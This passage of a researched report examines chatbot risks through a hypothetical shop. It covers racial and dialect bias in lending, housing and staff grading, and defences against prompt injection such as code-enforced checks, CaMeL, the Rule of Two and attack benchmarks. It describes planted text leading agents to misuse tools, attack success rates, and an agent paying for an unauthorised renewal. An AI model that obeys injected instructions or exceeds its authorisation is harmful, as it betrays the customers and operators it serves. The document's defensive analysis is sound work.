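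The housing audit relied on stated race, but customers seldom mention their race to a company. Samad and colleagues cite this objection and acknowledge the limitation. The objection applies less to *Dialect vs Demographics* because that paper compared two kinds of cue, and its results support the objection.

The new study restricted answers to yes, no or a number, so it could not have detected the failure Harvey and colleagues found, in which Rufus answered a different question. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each result separately. For Larkfield, this would mean testing the dialects its customers write in, and names if the chatbot can see them.

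### The leasing chatbot that turned away voucher holders

An operator's own instructions can also make a chatbot discriminate. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman, wanted to rent a flat near Chicago from Harbor Group Management. She had a housing choice voucher, a federal subsidy for tenants on low incomes. According to her lawsuit, the company's leasing chatbot told her that the company did not accept vouchers.

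She complained to Open Communities, a local fair housing organisation, which investigated and then joined her in suing Harbor and its chatbot vendor, PERQ, in September 2023. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) alleges that the companies had programmed the chatbot to detect voucher holders and refuse them all. It adds that refusing voucher holders could discriminate by race because 85% of those in the Chicago area were Black. The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024) reports that the investigation covered 99 properties, while Open Communities (2024) puts the number at over 100.

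The parties settled in January 2024, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reports that the companies admitted no wrongdoing and kept any payment confidential. Harbor agreed not to reject applicants solely because they used vouchers, and to report its voucher applications and denials in eight states for two years. PERQ agreed not to supply any client with a chatbot that broke the Fair Housing Act by automatically rejecting voucher holders. PERQ's promise could matter more than Harbor's, because one vendor's chatbot can give the same reply to many landlords' applicants.

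If the allegations were true, the chatbot worked as its operator intended, and nobody had manipulated it. Open Communities describes it as "preprogrammed", so it may not have used a language model. A better model would not have helped, since one that follows instructions more reliably would also follow discriminatory instructions more reliably.

The racial claim was one of disparate impact, because the alleged rule mentioned vouchers and not race. The US Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but federal support for them has since weakened. In January 2026 the US housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed to remove its rules on disparate impact and leave the question to the courts. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that courts would then have no department regulations to guide them in deciding when such claims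 can succeed. HUD had not adopted a final rule when Samad and colleagues wrote in June. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* notes that Illinois law forbids discrimination based on a tenant's source of income, whatever the effect on any racial group. This gives landlords in the state a simpler reason not to copy the alleged policy.

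### Filters that flag a dialect

A filter that an operator adds to stop attackers could also introduce bias if it blocks some dialects more than others. Haq and Saldías cite research in which filters for harmful language disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, even when it didn't mention race. Differences in grammar and word choice could be enough to change whether a filter flags a message.

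That research doesn't show that filters for prompt injection make the same mistake. Those filters look for attempts to give the model instructions, which have no obvious connection with dialect. The risk is more direct when one filter has to stop both abuse and attacks, as many operators want. If Larkfield made its filter for abusive messages stricter after a prank, the filter could block Curtis's question about the trimmer before it reached the model.

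## Biased recommendations in lending and staff assessment

Curtis can see that the chatbot misunderstood his question, but he can't see the recommendations a model gives a company's staff about him. Suppose Larkfield lets customers pay for expensive mowers in instalments. A language model reads each application and recommends approving or refusing it, and an employee makes the decision, an arrangement known as decision support. In some companies, a program makes the decision instead by applying a fixed rule to the recommendation.

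The harm from a biased recommendation depends on how the lender or employer uses it. An employee who checks each application herself may notice the bias, but one with 200 applications to clear in a morning will probably accept most of the model's recommendations. If a program refuses everyone below a certain score, nobody checks for bias before the refusal.

Researchers have mostly tested the model on its own, by giving it applications and recording its recommendations. This shows what the model would recommend to a company that used it. None of the mortgage studies documents a lender that refused somebody on the model's advice.

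### Identical mortgage applications, different race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues made six versions of each of 1,000 real American mortgage applications. They described the applicant as Black or white and assigned one of three credit scores, keeping income, debts, property value and everything else the same. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

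GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants, about the same effect as taking 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The gaps were wider for people with weaker credit, reaching 13.3 points for approvals and 0.47 points for interest at a score of 654. That interest gap would add about $35,700 to the cost of an average loan over 30 years.

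The researchers repeated the test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All seven suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, though the approval gap was less consistent, partly because Meta's models approved nearly everyone. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to only 74% of requests about Black applicants, but to almost all requests about white applicants. Gemma's evasions when a user said he was Black may have had a similar cause.

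The researchers used 1,000 approved loans with known repayment histories to test whether race was standing in for some real risk missing from the application. Black and white borrowers had fallen behind on payments about equally often, and real lenders had charged them similar interest once credit risk was taken into account. GPT-4 Turbo also suggested similar interest rates for both groups when it wasn't given the borrower's race, but it suggested higher rates for Black borrowers when it was.

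Lenders probably wouldn't tell a model an applicant's race, but they may well give it a name and address. With names that most people perceive as Black or white, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points for approvals and 0.10 points for interest rates. Replacing a city that has few Black residents with one that has many raised the suggested rate by 0.06 points and made no clear difference to approvals.

Adding one sentence that told GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest gap by about 60%, to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

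### Different reasons for the same refusal

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results from such instructions. The audit, released in November, changes the applicant's neighbourhood and never mentions race.

The researchers took applications that real lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave models two versions of each application. One was as recorded, and the other replaced the area's relative income and share of minority residents with figures from a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with nearly the same relative income. They ran the resulting 8,373 pairs on four models with four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations (8,373 × 2 × 4 × 4).

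All four were small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama with extra training on finance, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Without a fairness instruction, the first three refused the same application clearly more often when it appeared to come from a minority area. In the worst case, Llama refused 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic areas of New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from White areas.

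The table shows the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No fairness instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama trained on finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Directly telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood halved Llama's gap but hardly changed the other models' gaps. A more general instruction to be fair and obey credit discrimination law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points.

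Mistral's average gap was only 0.6 points, so an audit of approvals alone would have passed it. But the researchers also had the models choose reasons for each refusal from the nine that American lenders report to the government, which include too much debt, too little collateral and "other". When Mistral refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area of New York, it gave "other" as a reason 51.3% of the time for the original and 7.7% for the White-area version. An applicant who is told that her debts are too high can pay some off or show that the figure is wrong, but she can't act on "other".

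Some of the more specific reasons were no better. Llama cited collateral more often for minority areas, even though the size of the loan relative to the property was identical. The finance model cited credit history more often for these areas, although it had no information about it. Fairness instructions tended to make the reasons vaguer. Minority areas got "other" as the reason significantly more often in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group. With the general fairness instruction, this rose to 35.

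### Why the instructions helped in only one study

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Bowen and colleagues tested the no-bias sentence on a large commercial model, while Agarwal and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single chip. A model can also easily recognise a line reading "Race: Black" as something it should ignore, whereas an area's income looks more like ordinary financial information.

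The applications differed too. Those in the November audit had no credit scores, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they had so little other information. Real lenders had refused all of these applications but approved 92% of the earlier sample. Bowen and colleagues found wider gaps for riskier loans, so a set of refused applications would probably show more disparity.

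The November audit also has a technical problem. The researchers sent all their prompts in a chat format that most of the models were not trained on. This could have weakened the system message, which contained the fairness instructions. Bowen and colleagues put their fairness instructions right next to the question.

I would not read the later study as a refutation of the earlier one.

The later results show that a lender can't assume a fairness instruction that worked on one model will work on another. A simpler remedy in this case was to leave out the share of an applicant's neighbours who belong to minorities, which a lender has no good reason to give a model.

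### Equal approvals from a model that still encodes race

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. The model passed this usual test for bias, approving 27.1% of applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names, a difference well within chance.

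Gemma processes text in 48 layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers then calculated the average difference between the numbers for Black and White names at each layer. The difference grew steadily through the model, then almost vanished at the last layer, just before the answer.

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added it back artificially. They replaced h, the list of numbers at some layer, with h + αμ, where μ is the average difference at that layer and α sets the strength of the push. They pushed 32 approved applications with White names towards the Black average. In some of the middle layers, the strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Pushing approved applications with Black names towards the White average had little effect. Adding differences between names of the same race also had little effect,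 so the refusals weren't simply caused by any change of name disturbing the model.

The direction varies between models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, decisions about applicants with Black names were easier to flip. Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving coherent answers when pushed, so its test results were inconclusive.

The strongest push was 40 times the average difference, far more than any real name would produce. The experiment therefore shows that the model's encoding of race is connected to its decisions, but not that Gemma will discriminate in practice. Encoding race isn't necessarily a fault, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may have legitimate uses for such information.

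In another test, a second model searched for underwriting instructions that would disadvantage Black applicants without mentioning race. The results of four searches varied widely. With the most effective instructions, Gemma approved 37.6% of applications with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. With the least effective, it approved 19.6% and 17.8%. An operator could make a model discriminate with instructions that look neutral, and an audit done before the instructions changed would not reveal it.

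### What lenders are known to use

Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, many of them for underwriting or sorting documents. But "AI" in such surveys includes statistical models much older than chatbots. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to let an off-the-shelf language model underwrite mortgages. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict credit risk less well than conventional models when the data comes in tables. They think lenders are more likely to use language models to extract information from documents for a conventional model, and bias could enter there as well.

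In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general alleged that this was partly because the model used the average loan default rate at the college each applicant had attended. No court ruled on the allegations. The state called the model AI, but the allegations concern a model that scored applicants on set variables and don't mention a language model, so the case isn't evidence about chatbots.

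### A gap of six points

Suppose Larkfield receives 1,000 instalment applications from each of two groups, and its model recommends approving 600 from one and 540 from the other. The approval rates are 60% and 54%, a gap of 6 percentage points and a ratio of 0.90 (54 ÷ 60). American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 in hiring as a warning sign, so Larkfield's ratio would not raise concern by that standard. If the approval rates were 16% and 10%, the gap would still be 6 points but the ratio would be 0.63.

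You can't tell from either number whether the difference is justified. If 600 people in one group and 540 in the other would repay, and the model approves exactly those people, everyone who would repay gets credit. To equalise the approval rates, Larkfield would have to lend to 60 people who won't repay or refuse 60 who will. But if both groups repay equally well, the same 6-point gap means the model is turning away good customers from one of them.

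A counterfactual audit avoids this difficulty because the two applicants in each pair have identical finances. It can't show whether those finances reflect earlier discrimination, and its average can hide differences that cancel out. Gemma treated 22 of the 1,500 pairs differently, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one, so the average gap was close to zero. If it had favoured each name 150 times, the gap would have been zero even though the name had changed the decision in 300 pairs.

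Larkfield refuses 400 people in one group and 460 in the other. Suppose the model gives "other" as the only reason for 10% of the first group's refusals and 30% of the second's. Raising the second group's approval rate to 60% would make the two groups' approval rates equal, but 120 people in the second group would still have no usable explanation, compared with 40 in the first.

### Grading contact centre staff

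Companies have also begun using language models to assess contact centre staff. Supervisors traditionally review fewer than 5% of calls, so the models grade the rest. The grades can affect pay and promotion.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They did this work at Observe.AI, which sells contact-centre software. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. The researchers then changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the employee's name, and counted how often the answer reversed. They also reran unchanged transcripts to see how often the answers reversed anyway.

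| What changed | Answers reversed, average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% |
| Name suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name and pronouns suggesting another gender | 6.8% |
| The employee's past scores | 9.0% |
| Name and phrases suggesting another ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

Names alone had a small effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. Cultural phrases, such as a few words of Spanish, had a larger effect. This resembles the finding that models can respond to dialect even when they are careful about stated race, although adding phrases also changes the transcript itself.

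The biggest effect came from notes from earlier coaching, which changed about one answer in six even though the call was the same. Coaching history is not a protected trait, but it could still make discrimination worse, because an unfair grade one month may become a coaching note that lowers the next month's grade.

Claude Sonnet 4 reversed the fewest answers when transcripts were altered (5.4%), and Llama 3.2 3B reversed the most (13.0%). Claude Sonnet 4 had also checked whether the altered transcripts kept their meaning, and the researchers discarded those that failed, which may have lowered its reversal rate. DeepSeek-R1 reversed 10.9%, but it also reversed 9.0% when the transcript was unchanged, so its result mainly reflects unreliability. Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed 10.6%, but none when the transcript was unchanged.

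The reversal rate counts changes in both directions, so it can't show which employees are disadvantaged. It also doesn't show that anyone lost pay, since the researchers produced these grades for the experiment.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tried fairness instructions on eight of the models. Reversals fell in seven of them, by 1.3 to 4.2 points, and rose slightly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results are better than those of the November mortgage audit, but well short of the improvement that one sentence produced in GPT-4 Turbo.

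### The law on automated credit decisions

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and some other traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in its Regulation B. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes the CFPB's change to the regulation, Regulation B had included an "effects test" that allowed disparate impact claims since 1977.

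The CFPB removed the test this year. Its new rule, published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, states that the act does not recognise disparate impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau had already changed its own practice. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

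Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that courts may not accept this reading of the act. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second lawsuit against the rule.

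The change matters a great deal for language models because they can produce the kind of gap that Agarwal and colleagues found without anyone intending it, and a regulator looking for intent could miss it. A lender that deliberately used a model to charge Black applicants more would still be breaking the law. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and HUD has proposed dropping its own disparate impact rules under that law.

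States can go further than the federal government, and New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule. In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike the rule down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

The main changes in the April rule don't concern a lender's duty to explain a refusal. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Regulation B requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons, and citing its internal standards is not enough. Whatever happens to disparate impact, a lender would therefore be taking a legal risk if it passed on a model's unexplained "other" or cited a credit history that the model was never given.

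Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 to make companies take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI plays a substantial part in lending, hiring and other important decisions. Legislators later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. Among other duties, providers of these systems must look for bias in their data and reduce it. The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Politicians have reopened both the Colorado and the EU law, so a company should check the current text before relying on any of these dates.

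EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The restriction may therefore still apply if a lender's employee approves the model's recommendations without questioning them.

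## Which safeguards the cases support

The incidents and experiments most strongly support checks written in ordinary code, though there are harms that no code can catch. These checks can hold even when an attacker controls everything the model writes, because they don't depend on a filter recognising the attack or a person paying attention. An employee who approves every recommendation without reading it gives a loan applicant no real protection and wouldn't stop a thief.

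### Checks that hold when the model is deceived

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), tells designers to assume that attackers can make a model misuse its tools. David C writes that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Larkfield can therefore judge a safeguard by imagining that the attacker writes the tool calls directly.

| Safeguard | Attacker's gain without it | Attacker's gain with it |
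|---|---|---|
| Code checks the login before any order tool runs | Nadia's trimmer, if he knows her order number | Nothing, unless he also has her login |
| The order tool opens only the logged-in customer's orders | Every order in the shop, one number at a time | His own orders |
| The payment system caps refunds | As many refunds as the chatbot will grant | Refunds up to the cap |
| Nadia approves any new address | Her trimmer, through a sentence planted on a product page | Nothing, if she reads the address |

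*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a furniture shop's chatbot that can cancel orders and file returns. It suggests two ways to keep one customer from returning another's purchases. The shop can ask for credentials whenever the model tries to act, or it can confine the model to one customer's data for the whole session. Asking every time is less convenient, but it also protects someone who has walked away from a shared computer.

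A spending cap limits losses even if the system can't tell who deserves a refund. If the chatbot granted 100 improper refunds in one day, each for a £120 trimmer, Larkfield would lose £12,000. If the payment system stops automatic refunds at £600 a day, only five go out and the rest wait for an employee. The cap has to count by day and by account, because a limit per conversation resets with every new chat. Attackers could still use up the £600 early in the day and leave honest customers waiting.

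OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. A refund threshold therefore belongs in the payment system, where the model can't override it. The guide also describes a problem that a cap would miss, in which an agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter a new contract.

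Actions that can't be undone need a person's approval. Larkfield can cancel a store credit, but it will struggle to recover a trimmer sent to a thief. OpenAI advises showing the approver the proposed effect and its destination. The software should show Nadia the address from the tool call itself, because a deceived model might describe it wrongly. The approval request also has to reach the right person, which it didn't in the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow.

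None of the four checks catches a customer who lies about a cracked handle.

### Designs that keep outside text away from the tools

Nadia may click "approve" without reading the address, so it would be safer if a stranger's sentence could not alter the tool call at all. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs:

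- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan-then-execute:** the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only something simple, such as yes or no.
- **Dual model:** one model has tools but never reads outside text. A second model reads the text but has no tools, and ordinary software passes its answers along without showing them to the first.
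- **Code-then-execute:** the model writes a complete program, which then runs on the outside text.
- **Context minimisation:** the software deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a query.

For the furniture shop, they consider the action selector and context minimisation. They illustrate context minimisation with a customer who asks for a quote on a car and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model turns his message into a search of current offers, and the software then deletes the message. The model writes its reply without the text about the discount or anything else the search left out, such as his need for seven seats.

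Every design makes the chatbot somewhat less useful. A fixed list of actions blocks honest requests that nobody foresaw. Under a fixed plan, planted text can still change the contents of an email that the plan includes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason through ten applications but don't measure how well the designs protect them. They also assume that the furniture chatbot doesn't retrieve product reviews, but the plugin study found that some real shops' chatbots do.

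David C passes on a simpler rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, after Larkfield's chatbot read a question that an outsider had posted on a product page, it could do only what an outsider may do, so it couldn't change Nadia's address.

### CaMeL and the price of a fixed plan

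*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, introduces CaMeL, which develops the program-writing design furthest. For Nadia's request, a model would use only her message to write a short program that fetches order 4417, checks that it hasn't shipped, and changes the address to the one she gave. Separate software runs the program, tags each value with its origin and who may see it, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. The sentence on the product page can't add a step to the program, and an address taken from that page would carry the wrong tag.

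*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results. On AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents that use tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL processed about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended agent, which increases costs because developers charge by the amount of text. Its creators also showed that data could still leak through side channels, which are indirect signals such as whether the program takes a particular step.

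Seven points of lost usefulness looks like a bargain, but AgentDojo made planning easy. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of its 97 tasks required an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all did, 20 of them about shopping. A checkout page might instruct the buyer to log in first, for example, and the agent had to follow that instruction while ignoring planted ones. With GPT-4o as the model, the results were:

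| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filters outside text | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | Filters outside text | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tools by rules that it updates | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
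| CaMeL | Runs a program written in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With each of the four models in the main comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. The attacks followed one well-known template, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is weak against the newest models, so the test is better evidence about usefulness than about security. The researchers also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which ruled out the approvals a shop could use.

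Larkfield's loss would be far smaller than these figures. The shopping tasks averaged about nine steps, with 39 tools available, while Nadia's request takes two tool calls that the model can plan from her first message. A fixed plan is reasonable for a chatbot that does a few predictable jobs, though it suits a general assistant poorly.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a defence that leaves the agent free to change its plan but checks each tool call just before it runs. The software derives the agent's permissions from the authenticated user's request, and nothing the model writes can widen them. On eight tests, the defence reduced agents' usefulness by at most three points. Most of the protection came from comparing a call's effects with what the user had authorised. Larkfield's order system makes the same comparison when it rejects a request for a neighbour's order.

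An automated attacker that adapted to PACE failed on all 30 targets. With so few targets, the attacker's true success rate could still be nearly 10%. The tested version of PACE can also let through some calls that one of its two checks has rejected, so the researchers' formal guarantees don't fully cover it.

Researchers also disagree about what a defence should guarantee. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) proposes comparing an agent with a hypothetical copy that follows the same plan but ignores instructions in untrusted text. If Nadia asks the chatbot to email her receipt to her accountant, both agents send it, so the disclosure is legitimate. If only the real agent sends it to a stranger, the injection caused the disclosure. This method avoids the need for a separate rule for every permitted disclosure, but it would not catch a thief who simply asks the chatbot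 for Nadia's parcel, because both agents would treat his request as the plan.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, gives designers a quick test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

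An agent that needs all three shouldn't act on its own. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

The rule fits the data leaks well. The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce needed all three properties, so removing any one of them would have stopped it.

Larkfield's chatbot also has all three properties, since it reads messages from the public, opens orders and changes addresses. Meta's closest example is a public travel assistant that searches the web and holds customers' private information. Meta would have a person confirm every booking or payment, and would stop the assistant from visiting web addresses it had made up. Larkfield could likewise have Nadia confirm each change, or run a separate chatbot for general questions that can't open orders.

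Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may approve actions without checking them. It has published no measurement of how much the rule helps. The company's support assistant met all three conditions during the Instagram takeovers, and the check meant to protect account owners had a bug. A system can follow the rule in its design and still fail if nobody tests the check.

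### Training, prompts and filters

Code can cap the credit for a late parcel, but it can't easily judge whether the customer deserves one. For such decisions, an operator depends partly on the model's resistance to manipulation, supported by filters and instructions. These safeguards make a successful attack less likely but don't limit the damage if one occurs.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), a test released in June by employees of the software vendor StackOne, measured how often attacks on recent models succeed. It has 215 scenarios across 24 business services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. In each, an honest user makes a request that leaves something open, such as sending a summary to whoever manages an account. The attacker can write only where outsiders' text might appear, such as in a support ticket or customer note, and fills that gap with a different recipient,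 link or message. An AI model writes a new attack each time and gets up to five attempts, with feedback from a judge.

Without a filter, attacks succeeded at least partly in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 64% to 73% against three GPT-5.4 models, and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are upper bounds because Dingeto and Leeney kept only the scenarios, out of 1,731 candidates, in which an attack had worked at least partly against Claude Haiku 4.5. They attribute the 47-point gap between Sonnet and Haiku to training, but choosing scenarios in which attacks had already worked against Haiku must have created some of it.

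Clear requests helped a lot. When the user set an explicit limit, such as allowing changes only to a description, two other kinds of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time against any model.

Dingeto and Leeney also built a filter, AgentRedGuard, which reads each tool result before the model does. They tested it on scenarios where an attack had already succeeded against the same model:

| Model | Attacks succeeding without the filter | With the filter |
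|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9% | 10.9% |

AgentRedGuard added about 39 milliseconds per result and flagged none of 110 realistic harmless ones. Because that sample is small, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, a shop that retrieves 100,000 harmless passages a month would have 2,700 of them wrongly blocked. In a separate set of attacks, AgentRedGuard detected 99.2%, while the older filter PromptGuard 2 detected none.

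The researchers tested AgentRedGuard by replaying the same attacks with the filter on, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Milad Nasr and others tailored attacks to each of twelve previously published defences. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

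Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent, which enforces its rules in code, against an adaptive attack written to defeat it. With a small Qwen model as the agent, Progent cut the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This fits the idea that rules in code are harder to beat than filters. But the test used one weak model and one handmade attack, and the researchers say a stronger, automatically optimised attack might succeed more often.

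In AgentDyn, extra training gave the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions completed 55% of tasks, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded. Stricter prompts are easy to add and worth having, but they often failed to stop tool misuse in the plugin study and CRAFT's attacks on airline agents.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

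In his December 2025 article for the NCSC, David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection. He recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and distrusts any product that claims to stop them. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

Leading developers largely agree. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models do better on some tests, though Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to fraud depended on the framework it ran in.

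Willison (2025) argues that a defence which works 99% of the time is not good enough. He rejects the defence that no security is perfect, because developers can fully prevent SQL injection, and if they make a mistake they can fix it and be fully protected again. Narisetty and colleagues accept that filters and training offer no guarantee but still see them as a useful layer of defence.

Willison's standard is right for anything code can check, so Larkfield has no excuse for even a 1% chance of opening a neighbour's order. The standard is too strict for a small credit on a late parcel, because human staff also misjudge such cases and a cap limits the loss. CaMeL is designed to protect the tools even if the model is fooled, so it doesn't refute David C, who cites it with approval.

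### Testing, records and off switches

The easiest useful test bypasses the model. A tester logs in as one customer and asks the order system directly for another customer's orders, using requests like those a manipulated model might send. If any succeed, no improvement to the model will make the chatbot safe. OpenAI likewise advises following an attack through to the affected system and confirming that the control there limits the damage.

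Testers should then attack the model, changing their approach when an attempt fails. In a smaller AgentRedBench experiment with 96 scenarios, allowing repeated attempts raised the attack success rate by 13.6 percentage points. Letting the attacker learn from feedback added another 8.3 points, though chance could explain the second increase. Larkfield's testers should also get an honest request granted before they try to cheat the model, because this made every agent in TACT-Bench easier to cheat.

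The visible transcript may not show why something went wrong, as with the plugins' forged chat histories. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Failed calls deserve particular attention because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

OpenAI is more cautious about keeping so much text. Its minimum record covers who started the task, the relevant context with sensitive content reduced or removed, each tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. The caution is justified because stored conversations can leak too, as Chat & Ask AI's open database showed. If Larkfield handles 100,000 messages a month, an open database would expose 3.6 million messages if the company keeps them for three years, but only about 100,000 if it keeps them for a month.

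A short retention limit can also destroy evidence. Meta discovered the Instagram flaw 44 days after the breach began, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost its records of the first two weeks. Larkfield could delete chat text after a month but keep the account, action and result of each tool call for a year. These records would show which addresses had changed without preserving what Nadia wrote about her move.

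An operator also needs to be able to switch off one tool without closing the whole chatbot. Larkfield could suspend address changes and still tell customers where their parcels are. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. After an agent is stopped, a token it has already passed to another service may remain valid, and revoking a token doesn't halt work already under way. Staff should practise both steps before an emergency.

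A switch helps only after someone notices the problem. An automatic alarm for a jump in password resets might have alerted Meta sooner, and Larkfield could set one for address changes.

### Audits for unequal treatment

Curtis is logged in, is asking about his own trimmer and isn't attacking anyone, so every check that stops the thief lets Curtis's question through. The chatbot can still answer it badly, and a filter that flags his dialect could make his service worse.

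Restricting what a model can read protects private data, and it can also remove details that could bias its decisions, such as the racial makeup of a loan applicant's neighbourhood. But Larkfield can't remove the dialect from a customer's question without rewriting it, which might change its meaning.

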